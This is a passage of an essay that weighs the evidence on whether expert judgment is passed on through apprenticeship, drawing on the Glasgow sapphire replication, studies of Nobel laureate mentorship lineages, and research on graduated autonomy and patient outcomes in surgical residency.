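When Collins pressed Donald to explain, he first said that after working with someone for a week "you either trust them or you don't", which sounds like Polanyi's apprentice submitting to authority. He then gave a better reason. Checkhov would suggest a small change and the measurement would improve, or he would warn that a change would make things worse and, when they tried it, it did. So the group had been able to check a series of his small predictions quickly. This is close to the kind of feedback that Kahneman and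 Klein want before anyone relies on an expert's intuition, and it made Checkhov something like a proven master before he had passed the main test in front of them. Donald was speaking after the success of 1999, though, and may have remembered Checkhov's correct predictions better than his wrong ones.

A group that can't repeat a result can give up, keep trying, arrange a visit or report that it couldn't confirm the finding. The surer its members are that the result is real, the longer they will keep trying. A physicist who regularly built helium–neon lasers told Collins that the lasers take so much patience to start that, if you didn't know they could work, "you would never believe it". Successful replication creates trust, but in Glasgow the trust came first and kept the group trying until it succeeded.

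If the Moscow result had been false, trust would have kept the Glasgow group trying just as long. They were still fairly safe from accepting a false result, because trust affected only how many times they tried. To succeed, they needed a crystal that rang for long enough, and their hopes could not change how long it rang.

### Saying how hard it was

Collins suggests that papers should report how difficult a result was to get. In his invented example, a paper states that the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and that a new sample now takes around 7 two-hour runs, with a range from 1 to 13. Anyone who gave up after a morning would then know that they had stopped too early.

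This would take little effort, and it shows that at least part of what the Glasgow group called patience could be written down in a sentence or two. Readers still wouldn't know what to adjust during all those runs. Scientists might also be reluctant to do it, since Collins concedes that, by current convention, admitting to 165 runs looks like weakness.

### Getting there from the book

In July 1999, within weeks of Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire. Collins reports this but gives no details. A group at the University of Western Australia, possibly the same one, published a much fuller account of its own work. Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, reached 140 million at room temperature with niobium wire, though tungsten gave them only 60 million.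 They cite the Moscow group's book for the importance of the surface where the wire touches the crystal, and they use an equation from it for the energy lost through the wire. Then they measured what the length of the wire and a layer of grease each did to Q:

| Wire length | Q with a clean crystal | Q with a greased crystal |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 10 million | 55 million |
| 36.5 mm | 20 million | 90 million |
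| 37.5 mm | 100 million | 150 million |
| 38.0 mm | 29 million | 95 million |

With a clean crystal, one extra millimetre of wire raised Q from 20 million to 100 million. Someone who happened to choose 36.5 millimetres could have measured 20 million all week and concluded that the crystal was poor, so it isn't surprising that good laboratories failed for years. But the table sets out much of what made the experiment seem like black magic. The Australian work is the best reason to doubt that a visit was necessary. A visit could still have been useful, since Perth had been one of the places trying without success, and a week with Checkhov might have saved a lot of time.

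The craft soon became routine. In *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting* (2003), Willems and Busby mentioned in less than a sentence that they had polished their wires and greased them with lard. They measured Qs of at least 200 million in two 40-kilogram sapphires. Other physicists stopped using thread. Granata and colleagues balance a disk on a curved surface, without a clamp, and their measurements of friction agree to within a few percent. In *Mechanical Characterisation of Silicon for the ETpathfinder Test Masses* (2025), about three suspensions per sample were enough, and their results agreed within 10%. These measurements used disks rather than the cylinders that Glasgow hung from threads, and the support must touch the disk at a point that stays still. *Cryogenic Mechanical Loss of GaAs/AlGaAs Crystalline Coatings* (2026) also notes this second limit.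 Even so, better apparatus removed much of the need for an apprenticeship in greasing thread.

### An excuse for any failure

If a skilled experimenter can fail because they lack knowledge that nobody has written down, a scientist whose result is wrong can always blame the people who couldn't repeat it. Checkhov's explanation about the crystal would have sounded the same if it had been dishonest, though as far as anyone knows it was honest.

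Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial, retold the sapphire story when many scientists were worried about results other laboratories couldn't reproduce. It repeated the biologist Mina Bissell's warning that the drive to replicate could unfairly damage research that depends on techniques people learn better in person. A reader commented that defenders of STAP cells were using the same argument. Researchers in Japan had claimed to make these stem cells by putting ordinary cells under stress, and Nature had retracted the papers that summer. The editorial makes the sapphire case neater than it was. In its version, Western physicists struggled with lubricants for years until they noticed a Russian greasing thread on his nose. In Collins's account, lard worked too, and the Moscow group's book had already recommended pork fat.

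One remedy mentioned in the editorial is for scientists to film their methods. Video would have shown the short thread, and probably the experimenter greasing it on his nose. But someone has to decide what to film, and according to Nature, the hardest knowledge to pass on is whatever neither teacher nor pupil realises is important. The reader who brought up STAP cells had the better idea of letting other scientists come and sit at the bench. If an original researcher says the skill is hard to describe, it is fair to ask to watch, and someone who has the skill should be able to produce the result with visitors in the room.

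Psychologists have tested a version of the excuse. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and many colleagues, 2020) repeated ten replications whose designs the original researchers had objected to in advance. The teams revised the procedures, had experts review them, and ran the old and new versions side by side. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median effect was 0.04 with the old procedures and 0.05 with the revised ones, against 0.37 in the original studies. Faults that experts could find on paper were therefore not the main reason the effects had disappeared. A determined defender of tacit knowledge could still answer that reviewing a written procedure doesn't pass that knowledge on, and that nobody had spent a week in the original laboratory.

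That defence has some basis in how psychologists work. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed 16 replication projects in the Netherlands. Many of the researchers expected to follow the original instructions but soon found them unclear and had to ask the original authors. One assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, which she did by copying her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants first.

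To counter this excuse, the psychologists agreed beforehand on what would count as success and wrote it down. They often showed the plan to the original authors, who could object before anyone knew the result. In one project, the original study had found the predicted behaviour in 98% of participants, and the team debated whether to require 75% or 50% in a replication before settling on 75%. Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to invent a missing skill afterwards to explain a failure, but it didn't end every dispute. When a study run in several laboratories met its criteria in most of them but not all, some of the team thought the criteria had been too strict and the replication had really succeeded, while others said they had to report the result against the registered criteria. Some researchers whose replications failed also ran unplanned analyses to look for conditions under which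 the effect might still appear.

The sapphire physicists never had to agree on a threshold for success, because a long ring-down is hard to get by accident. Where success is less obvious, Collins's proposal about difficulty could also make it harder to keep blaming failure on a lack of practice. A scientist who has published that practised people succeed within 13 runs would find it awkward to tell a visitor who has failed after 100 runs under his supervision that she just needs more practice.

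## Nobel laureates and their students

The Glasgow physicists learned when to believe one kind of measurement, but nobody checked whether they also got better at choosing what to measure. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman came closer to that question in *Scientific Elite* (1977) by asking Nobel laureates about their training. Many had worked under other laureates. They may have learned good judgment from them, or able people may find each other and then help each other's careers. The later research is mostly an attempt to tell these explanations apart.

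### What the laureates said they learned

Zuckerman followed the careers of the American laureates who won between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as students or assistants under someone who also won a Nobel Prize. Ten laureate masters had between them trained as many as 30 of the American winners.

The laureates said they had mainly learned standards of work and a sense of which problems were important from their masters, rather than facts. Their masters had also encouraged them to take on big problems, even risky ones. Robert Kanigel's book *Apprentice to Genius* (1986), about four generations of drug and brain researchers, gives a similar account. In a passage that Nintil quotes, a student learns what makes a problem important "through the slow accretion of mumbled asides and grumbled curses" over years of working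 closely with someone.

This is research judgment, which a mentor would hope to pass on. But the people describing it had all won Nobel Prizes. Someone who spent the same years in the same laboratory and went on to an ordinary career may have heard the same curses and might have described the same lessons.

### How a dynasty can form without any teaching

Some of the sorting happens before a student meets a supervisor. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) found that the average science laureate grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentiles of socioeconomic status. More than half of the laureates Zuckerman studied had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians.

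Students and supervisors choose each other. In *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017) note that most of the laureates Zuckerman studied had been selective about whom they worked under, and later about whom they took on. Usually neither person had won yet, so they must have been judging each other by something other than the prize.

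A good laboratory also gives its students equipment, money and introductions. These make early results easier to get, and early results attract more support. The sociologist Robert Merton called this snowballing the Matthew effect. A supervisor's reputation can also help a former student much later. Zuckerman gives many examples of laureates who nominated their own protégés for the Nobel Prize and lobbied hard for them.

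Selection alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that a quarter of famous supervisors' students are exceptional, compared with one in twenty of other supervisors' students. Suppose also that one in five exceptional students wins a major prize, wherever they trained, and that nobody else does. Then 5% of the famous supervisors' students will win, compared with 1% of the others. The famous supervisors will look five times as good at training people, even though their training made no difference in this example. Any selective programme has this problem, including those that train alignment researchers.

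Chariker and colleagues searched an academic family tree of 57,831 scientists, 402 of them Nobel laureates, and found that laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants than other scientists did. They reassigned the prizes at random a thousand times and found that chance did not explain the pattern. But able people choosing each other would produce the same pattern, so even a very large family tree can't show whether mentoring helps produce laureates.

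Very long lineages are even weaker evidence that mentors pass on skill. *The Nobel family* (Tol, 2024) puts 696 of 727 science and economics laureates in a single tree and traces 668 of them back to Emmanuel Stupanus, a professor in seventeenth-century Basel. Stupanus argued against empirical evidence, so he probably wasn't the source of their skill at experiments. The tree that Chariker and colleagues used includes Michele Savonarola, a fifteenth-century physician with 13,620 academic descendants. Of these, 73 are laureates, or about 0.5%, slightly less than the share of laureates in the whole tree.

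Tol writes in LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) that, among people who deserve a Nobel Prize, studying under a laureate lowers the chance of winning one, though it presumably raises the chance of being considered. This would make sense if a famous teacher's name gets some weaker candidates considered.

A prize is also a much looser test of success than a working laser. The historian Elisabeth Crawford, criticising Zuckerman's work, argued that little separates laureates from other leading scientists except a series of decisions in Sweden. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* quotes a similar admission by mathematicians about the Fields Medal, their highest honour. The 1994 statement said that the medal's winners were only a selection from a much larger group whose impact was at least as great. If so, many excellent masters have no prize, and comparing masters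 with and without prizes will understate the effect of good teaching. Patronage makes the same comparison overstate that effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Supervisors who had not won yet

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to control for selection by looking at supervisors before they became famous. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They matched each future prizewinner (not necessarily of a Nobel) with other scientists who looked the same on 11 measures up to the year of the prize, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. Supervisors who look alike should attract similar students. Ma and colleagues also counted only those students of future winners who had graduated before the prize, and so could not have chosen their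 supervisor because of it.

These students still did much better than the students of the matched supervisors:

| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Ratio after further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Both of these, and in the top 25% for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The ratios hardly changed for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize. The further controls include the student's citations, number of co-authors and university. Other differences therefore seem to account for a good part of the raw gap, although controlling for a student's citations may also remove some of the effect of the supervisor's teaching.

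Ma and colleagues checked in several ways whether the two groups of students had been equally able to begin with. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a sample with IQ scores showed no difference between them. The future winners' students started out behind, with 28 citations a year against 37, and overtook the others only about ten years after graduating. That is roughly what would happen if their supervisors had taught them to take on harder problems that take longer to produce results.

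Other explanations are less flattering. A supervisor may choose students for boldness, which neither an IQ test nor a first job measures. The design rules out students choosing a supervisor because of the prize, but the supervisor could still use the prize to help them later. Even students who graduated ten years before the prize would often have had a prizewinner to nominate them by the time they were senior enough to win something themselves.

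Students whose supervisor belonged to the National Academy of Sciences had about 2.1 times the odds of being elected to it themselves, a bigger difference than having a future prizewinner as a supervisor made. This looks a lot like sponsorship, because existing members elect the new ones. But members also tend to be good scientists, so some of the difference could still come from their teaching.

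People have since overstated the study's findings. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, a 2026 article, cites it under a heading about "scientific proof" of mentors' influence, and repeats that the study's models explain 34% to 44% of the variance in students' success. Most of that explained variance comes from other factors in the models. When Ma and colleagues added whether the mentor was a future prizewinner, the figure rose by only about one percentage point.

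In Chemistry World, the network scientist Roberta Sinatra praised the study's controls but pointed out that it leaves out students who quit early or never published. Future prizewinners might have more such students if they are too busy with their own careers to look after weaker ones. A mentor with two outstanding students and eight dropouts would then look better than he is, because the study would count only the two.

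Another approach is to compare students of the same supervisor. Live Science's *Generation Gaps Matter for Students Seeking Hotshot Mentors* describes a study by Dean Malmgren and colleagues of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. Successful mathematicians' students did better if they came in the first third of the supervisor's career than in the last third. Supervisors were better known late in their careers, so this is decent evidence that reputation isn't the main benefit. The study doesn't show why the early students did better. They may just have had more of the supervisor's time.

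### Working on the mentor's topics or their own

A student who stays on a supervisor's subject can do well by inheriting a good problem, even without the skill to find one. Ma and colleagues found that students did better the more their topics differed from their mentor's, and the smaller the share of their papers they wrote with the mentor. In an older survey they cite, 62 productive mentors named their most successful protégés, and overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were much like their own. Mentors may therefore be poor judges of their protégés' success.

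This is the most encouraging finding on lineages for anyone who thinks judgment can be taught, because an ability to choose problems should carry over to a new subject. But independence could be a result of success as well as a cause. Ma and colleagues calculated the share of joint papers over a student's whole output. Someone who runs a laboratory for thirty years will write many papers without their old supervisor and probably drift into other subjects, while a student who leaves science early never gets the chance.

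Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, avoided that problem by limiting their main analysis to papers from before the end of training. They studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who each had one mentor as a graduate student and another as a postdoctoral researcher. They compared the words in abstracts to measure how similar each person's work was to each mentor's, and how similar the mentors' work was to each other's. Trainees were more likely to stay in academic research if their two mentors did dissimilar work and their own work resembled both. Liénard and colleagues concluded that trainees benefit from combining their two mentors' approaches.

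Liénard and colleagues counted trainees as successful if they went on to train at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, which 60% never did. This is a better measure of who got a permanent job than of who chose good problems. They acknowledge that two mentors in separate fields also know different people who might be hiring. In their model, facts about the mentors, such as how many people they had trained, predicted success better than the similarity of anyone's papers did. They tested whether successful trainees had moved to a more prolific mentor or a busier field, and found no sign of either. But they did not measure how able the trainees were at the start, and combining two fields well may take ability that no mentor supplied.

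Liénard and colleagues found that trainees did better if their work stayed close to their postdoctoral mentor's, while Ma and colleagues found that students did better if their work was less like their mentor's. Both findings could be right, because resembling a mentor may help a young scientist get a job, and moving away from the mentor's work over the following decades may help an established scientist win a prize.

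Having dissimilar mentors is also riskier than Liénard and colleagues' result suggests. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covered over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Scientists with several supervisors did better than those with one, but having supervisors from different specialities raised both the chance of later training many students and the chance of training none.

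### When supervisors were dismissed or died

Selection matters much less when good supervisors leave for reasons unrelated to their students. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to study all 690 people who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Within two years German mathematics lost 41 of its 224 professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while Hamburg and several other departments lost none.

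Waldinger measured the quality of a department by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier papers. He compared students in departments that had lost professors with students in departments that had not. An increase of one standard deviation in department quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of about 19%, and the chance that anyone would ever cite the student's work by 16 points, from about 30%.

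These large effects are the best evidence that good researchers improve their students' careers, because the government didn't dismiss anyone for having weak students. Some selection may remain. German students often changed university and usually started a dissertation only after four or five years of courses, so some later students may have avoided the damaged departments.

The study is about whole departments, though, and a department offers lectures, colleagues and a reputation as well as a supervisor. Times Higher Education reports that the students of highly cited professors suffered most, which suggests that the supervisor mattered a good deal. But these students also lost a patron, because most of the dismissed professors soon left Germany and would have found it hard to help anyone get a post there. Lost patronage explains why fewer students became professors more easily than it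 explains why their work was cited less, although it may have reduced citations too, since professors have more time to write papers that people cite.

In Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, the same dismissals did not reduce the output of established professors who lost good colleagues in their department. He thinks students depend more on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. It is equally possible that the professors had already learned what good colleagues could teach them.

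*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) provides another test by studying the collaborators of 112 leading scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. Collaborators far away lost as much as those nearby, and the dead scientists' connections to grant review panels made no detectable difference. It looks as if the collaborators had lost a source of ideas. Access to a leading scientist's ideas is a benefit, but it is different from learning the scientist's judgment, which a collaborator would have kept after the death.

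Leading scientists also seem to keep other people out of their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, papers in those fields by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6% on average, and the additional papers were especially likely to be highly cited. Some good outsiders had apparently stayed away while the star was alive, which gave the star's students an advantage that did not come from better judgment.

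### How much to credit to teaching

Teaching probably accounts for well under half of the fivefold difference in prizes. Ma and colleagues' controls reduced the difference to about twofold, and that still includes the effects of nominations by famous supervisors and of unrecorded qualities in the students. A doubling is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of teaching's effect, though the true effect could be larger because the controls may have removed some of it. Teaching probably had some effect, because students at German universities did worse after their universities lost good mathematicians.

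No one knows how much of the teaching was about judgment. A supervisor who showed students how to write a clear paper or answer a hostile referee would also improve their careers. Ma and colleagues offer tacit knowledge only as "a possible account" of their results, and ask future researchers to measure it directly. One way would be to give students of different supervisors pairs of old research proposals whose results the testers know, and see whether they get better at picking the more fruitful one over a few years. For now, the main evidence that laureates passed on a sense for important problems is their students' testimony.

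## Surgical residency and responsibility given by degrees

Surgeons have measured their own teaching in some detail, while nobody has directly measured what Nobel laureates teach their students. In some American hospitals, the teacher rates the learner straight after an operation, and staff record how the patient does over the next few weeks. Researchers can use these records to check whether learners become able to operate alone, and whether their teachers can tell.

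The learner is a resident, a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a speciality while working in a hospital. In general surgery, this training usually takes at least five years. The teacher is an attending, the fully qualified surgeon who supervises the resident and is responsible for the patient's care. Attendings give residents more independence in steps, as they show they can handle each one. This is graduated responsibility, which surgeons often call graduated autonomy.

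### From a pyramid to a rectangle

American surgeons once trained in what Johns Hopkins Medicine's *History* calls a haphazard series of attachments to individual practitioners. William Halsted, the first surgeon-in-chief at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, replaced this with a residency based on the German system. Delman and Lovasik (2026), in *The Churchill “Rectangular” Residency Program Transformed Surgical Education*, describe it as a steep pyramid. Eight interns started each year, four went on to a second year, and eventually one became chief resident. Halsted alone decided who advanced, and the chief stayed until Halsted thought he was ready. Halsted (1904), in *The training of the surgeon*, an address at Yale, called for a system that would produce "surgeons of the highest type". (Johns Hopkins Medicine says that he believed in a set period of training, but Liaw (2025), in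 *The Training of the Surgeon*, agrees with Delman and Lovasik that there was no guaranteed end date.)

Halsted trained 17 chief residents, and 11 of them founded similar programmes elsewhere. It is hard to know how much his teaching contributed to this, because each of the 17 had also outlasted seven competitors in the pyramid. The laureates' laboratories had a similar selection effect.

The pyramid system also left most of its trainees half trained. That did little harm while most surgeons had almost no training, and someone with two or three years at Johns Hopkins could go home as the best surgeon in town. But in the 1930s the new American Board of Surgery began to require at least three years of surgical training after the intern year, followed by a two-part examination, so people who had dropped out of a pyramid no longer qualified.

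Edward Churchill, a chief of surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, said in 1940 that "half a surgical training is about as useful as half a billiard ball". In his "rectangular" programme, the hospital took four residents a year instead of six, trained them for five years, and guaranteed all of them a place to the end. The Second World War delayed the programme. The residents who started in 1946 were the first to complete it, and most of the country then adopted it.

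Churchill kept graduated responsibility but disliked what he called the "intellectually sterile master-apprentice situation". He wanted residents to learn from a group of excellent surgeons, with no single personality dominating. This was sensible, because a resident who works under six attendings sees them do the same thing in different ways and is more likely to notice when one surgeon's way of doing it is only a habit.

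### One operation, four levels of help

Attendings used to decide informally how much of an operation to hand over to a resident. Many now describe the resident's share with the Zwisch scale, named after the thoracic surgeon Joseph Zwischenberger. *The Language of Progressive Autonomy* (George, 2017) defines the scale's four levels by what the attending does for more than half of the operation's critical portion.

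Gallbladder removal is a good example because surgeons do it so often. They usually work through small cuts, with a camera and long instruments, in five stages. They place ports for the instruments, clear the tissue around the gallbladder's duct and artery, clip and cut both, free and remove the gallbladder, and close the cuts. The second and third stages are the dangerous ones, because a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct can badly injure the patient.

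At the first level, Show and Tell, the attending does most of the dangerous part of the operation and explains the anatomy as she goes. The resident opens and closes the incision and watches in between.

At the second stage, Active Help, the resident does more of the work but the attending leads. She pulls the tissue to bring the right layer into view, points out the duct and tells the resident what comes next.

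The resident takes the lead at the third level, Passive Help, and the attending acts as a capable assistant. The attending's advice is now mostly about refining technique and keeping the operation safe. The resident has to set up each step and recognise the critical transitions, such as when enough of the duct is visible to clip it.

At the last level, Supervision Only, the attending volunteers no advice during most of the critical part of the operation. The resident can finish safely with a less experienced assistant, recover from most errors, and recognise when to ask for help.

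Several of these abilities are matters of judgment, even though the resident exercises them with his hands. Researchers counted 1,984 instructions from teacher to learner in ten gallbladder removals; 61% were about where to look and 39% were about moving the instruments. An attending can point at the duct on the screen far more easily than she could describe it in a textbook, much as Checkhov could show the Glasgow physicists how much care to take with a clamp.

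George uses the levels in conversation as well as for assessment. Before an operation, he and the resident agree on how much help to expect, sometimes setting different levels for different parts. If the resident needs more help than planned, George says that he is temporarily switching levels and explains why. Afterwards they discuss whether the resident reached the planned level and which skill is needed to reach the next one. George admits that he often finds it hard to give up control. Keeping the target level in mind helps him hold back, so the scale also helps train the teacher.

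### How ready residents are at the end

*Readiness of US general surgery residents for independent practice* (George, Bohnen, Williams et al., 2017) was the largest test of this system. In the study, 444 attendings in 14 general surgery programmes learned to use the Zwisch scale and a five-level scale of performance. They rated 536 residents across 10,130 procedures, immediately after each one. Of the performance ratings, 6,931 were for the 132 procedures that the American Board of Surgery lists as core, meaning graduates should be able to do them safely and independently.

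| | First year of residency | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Core procedures where the attending rated the resident practice-ready or better | 12.3% | 77.1% |
| All procedures where the resident had only passive help or supervision | 15.1% | 65.7% |

Residents improve a great deal, but in the final year attendings still rated nearly a quarter of core performances below the standard for independent practice. George and colleagues also estimated that in the last week of training, a typical resident would have a 90.5% chance of a competent rating on an average core procedure with an average patient. The chance fell to 84.6% for more complex patients and below 80% for the harder core procedures. MDedge reports a competent rating for 96% of appendix removals but 71% of partial colon removals.

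Residents had less independence than these ratings suggest. George and colleagues looked separately at the five core operations that residents did most in their last six months: removing a gallbladder or an appendix, repairing two kinds of hernia, and removing part of the colon. Just a third of the 357 ratings were Supervision Only. A few months later, many of these residents would be doing the same operations without an attending to supervise them.

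A "practice-ready" rating is less reliable than it sounds. SIMPL, the organisation whose phone app attendings use to record the ratings, defines it as ready to operate safely and independently "assuming resident consistently performs procedure in this manner". The attending therefore rates one performance and assumes the resident would repeat it. She has often helped throughout, so she has to guess how the resident would have done without her. The ratings can also depend on who is rating whom. *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback*, which used SIMPL records from 54 programmes, found that both autonomy and spoken feedback differed with the gender of the resident and the attending.

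Still, ratings are better than counting operations, the traditional way to decide whether a resident has done enough. In *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy in general surgery residents*, Stride, George and colleagues (2018) used the same 14 programmes to look for the number of operations after which most residents earned real autonomy. They found a clear number only for keyhole appendix removal (25). For the other four operations, the targets were less definite or higher than many residents would ever reach (52 for removing a gallbladder and 60 for removing part of a colon), and Stride and colleagues concluded that nobody should use such numbers to decide who is ready. Residents need repetition, but they evidently learn different amounts from the same number of cases.

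More recent ratings show a similar gap between ability and independence. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Underwood and colleagues of senior residents and fellows (surgeons taking further training) in cancer operations. In several types of operation, fewer than half of the trainees performed at a practice-ready level. Even those who did got the lowest level of supervision in less than a quarter of cases. The American College of Surgeons questions whether each programme had enough of these operations and whether they were core operations, since the liver and bile duct cases left out gallbladder removal.

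Some mismatch is also inevitable. The attending decides how much to help during the operation but rates the resident afterward, and she may have learned that he was ready only by watching him operate. Standing back also puts her patient at risk, while entering "practice-ready" on a phone afterward does not.

British surgical trainees seem to get more independence than American ones. *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* reports that final-year trainees did 56.5% of their groin hernia repairs unsupervised, and suggests that longer training may explain the difference.

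### Whether expert ratings match what happens to patients

All of this relies on the opinions of attendings, who could agree with each other and still be wrong. The best-known check is by Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*. They asked 20 surgeons in Michigan each to send in one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated the technique in each video from 1 to 5. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of the surgeons' patients.

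The systematic review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* reports large differences across 10,343 patients. The complication rate was 5.2% for surgeons in the top quarter and 14.5% for those in the bottom quarter. Death rates were 0.05% and 0.26%, and operations took an average of 98 and 137 minutes. In a smaller British study in the same review, by Mackenzie and colleagues, surgeons whose colon operations passed a video assessment had complications in 8.7% of patients, compared with 25% for those who failed.

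So experts can recognise skill that matters to patients from a single video that the surgeon chose. This is much better evidence than reputation, but there were only five surgeons in each quarter of the group, and less careful surgeons may also have been worse at things the video didn't show, such as looking after patients on the ward.

Later work on the Michigan surgeons found limits to what the ratings could predict. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared their ratings for gastric bypass with their results in another weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy. Top-rated surgeons had complications in 5.7% of those patients and bottom-rated surgeons in 5.5%, although the top group operated faster. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, patients of the best- and worst-rated surgeons had lost the same amount of weight a year after a bypass, and diabetes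 had cleared up slightly more often in patients of the worst-rated. A 2014 letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, pointed out that surgeons do gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, and that ratings might work less well where approaches vary.

These limits fit Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise is patchy and depends on quick feedback. A surgeon sees a leak within days, but whether a patient keeps weight off depends on much that happens after the patient goes home, so we can't expect a rating of neat stitching to predict it.

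The Michigan surgeons were all fully trained. For mentoring, it matters more whether a teacher can predict how a learner will do later, and the evidence on that is mixed. American programmes rate their residents on a national framework called Milestones. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that ratings near the end of surgical training were associated with complication rates in the surgeons' first years of practice. But Kendrick and colleagues found no association when they looked at 12,400 high-risk general operations on older patients. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, which reports that result, found that in primary care, supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication were associated with how new doctors' patients rated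 them a year later. Supervisors may be better at judging how a trainee treats people than at predicting rare complications, which also depend a lot on luck.

### Programmes whose graduates do better

Researchers can also test training without ratings, by comparing the outcomes of patients whose doctors trained in different places. In 2009 researchers did this for obstetricians, using 4.9 million births in Florida and New York and 4,124 doctors from 107 residency programmes. They ranked the programmes by the complication rates of their graduates' patients. Major complications affected 13.6% of women whose doctors trained in the bottom fifth of programmes, compared with 10.3% for the top fifth. *Using patient outcomes to assess surgical residency program performance* (Mathias, 2015) describes a similar result in general surgery, where patients did better if their surgeons had trained at a programme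 in the top third.

As with the laureates, selection may explain some of this. The obstetrics study adjusted for the doctors' scores on licensing examinations, and the ranking hardly changed. That is slight evidence against selection, but these examinations mostly test knowledge, so the best programmes could still be picking people with steadier hands or better judgement. If so, copying a famous programme's methods without its applicants may achieve very little.

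### Operating with nobody scrubbed in

Surgeons who want residents to have more independence need to show that it doesn't harm patients. The largest studies use data from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which record whether the attending surgeon was "scrubbed", meaning washed and gowned to operate.

Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, examined 1.3 million VA operations from 2004 to 2019. They matched the 138,750 that residents did with no attending scrubbed in to operations on similar patients by attendings alone, or by a resident and an attending together. Deaths and complications within 30 days were no different. Residents without a scrubbed attending took a median of 80 minutes, ten more than attendings working alone. Oliver and colleagues concluded that increasing residents'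 autonomy is both safe and needed.

That goes further than their results, because they compared patients whom attendings had chosen to leave to a resident. Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, asked what would have happened if attendings had not scrubbed in the 85% of operations where they did. There were too few operations without a scrubbed attending to match one to each of the others, so they used a statistical model with many controls. They estimated about 2 more deaths per 1,000 patients, in addition to the 14.5 who did die. The margin of error ran from almost zero to more than 4.

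Both results can be right if attendings stand back only when it is safe. Residents would then do well in the operations they are given, but would do worse if they were also given the rest. If so, the VA studies are partly evidence that attendings have learned to judge when a resident is ready for a particular patient. This is one of the few places in the literature where a master's judgment of a learner is tested independently.

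Kashner and colleagues' estimate is shaky. They found no clear effect of the attending scrubbing in general surgery, and urology patients were more likely to die when the attending scrubbed. This is probably because attendings scrubbed for the sickest patients and the model did not fully adjust for how sick they were.

In 91% of the operations where the attending did not scrub in, she was still in the room, and in the rest she was close by.

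The way researchers count operations is also a problem. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied heart surgery at Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, where a consultant is the equivalent of an attending. Residents completed 803 operations with no consultant scrubbed, and their patients did as well as matched patients of consultants, with 6 deaths in hospital against 12 among the consultants' patients. But the study left out another 114 operations in which a consultant scrubbed in partway through, because of complications or to help the operation progress. The residents' record therefore excludes most of the operations where they got into trouble. The VA studies probably have the same fault, since Kashner and colleagues count an attending who joined partway as scrubbed.

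Consultants stepped in during 114 of the 917 operations that residents began without a consultant at the table, or about one in eight. These residents were in their final months, with at least six years of heart surgery training and typically over 150 operations as the main surgeon under direct supervision, and the consultants had picked the cases. If one in eight operations still needed at least some help, then the safety of the other seven depended partly on having a consultant ready to give it.

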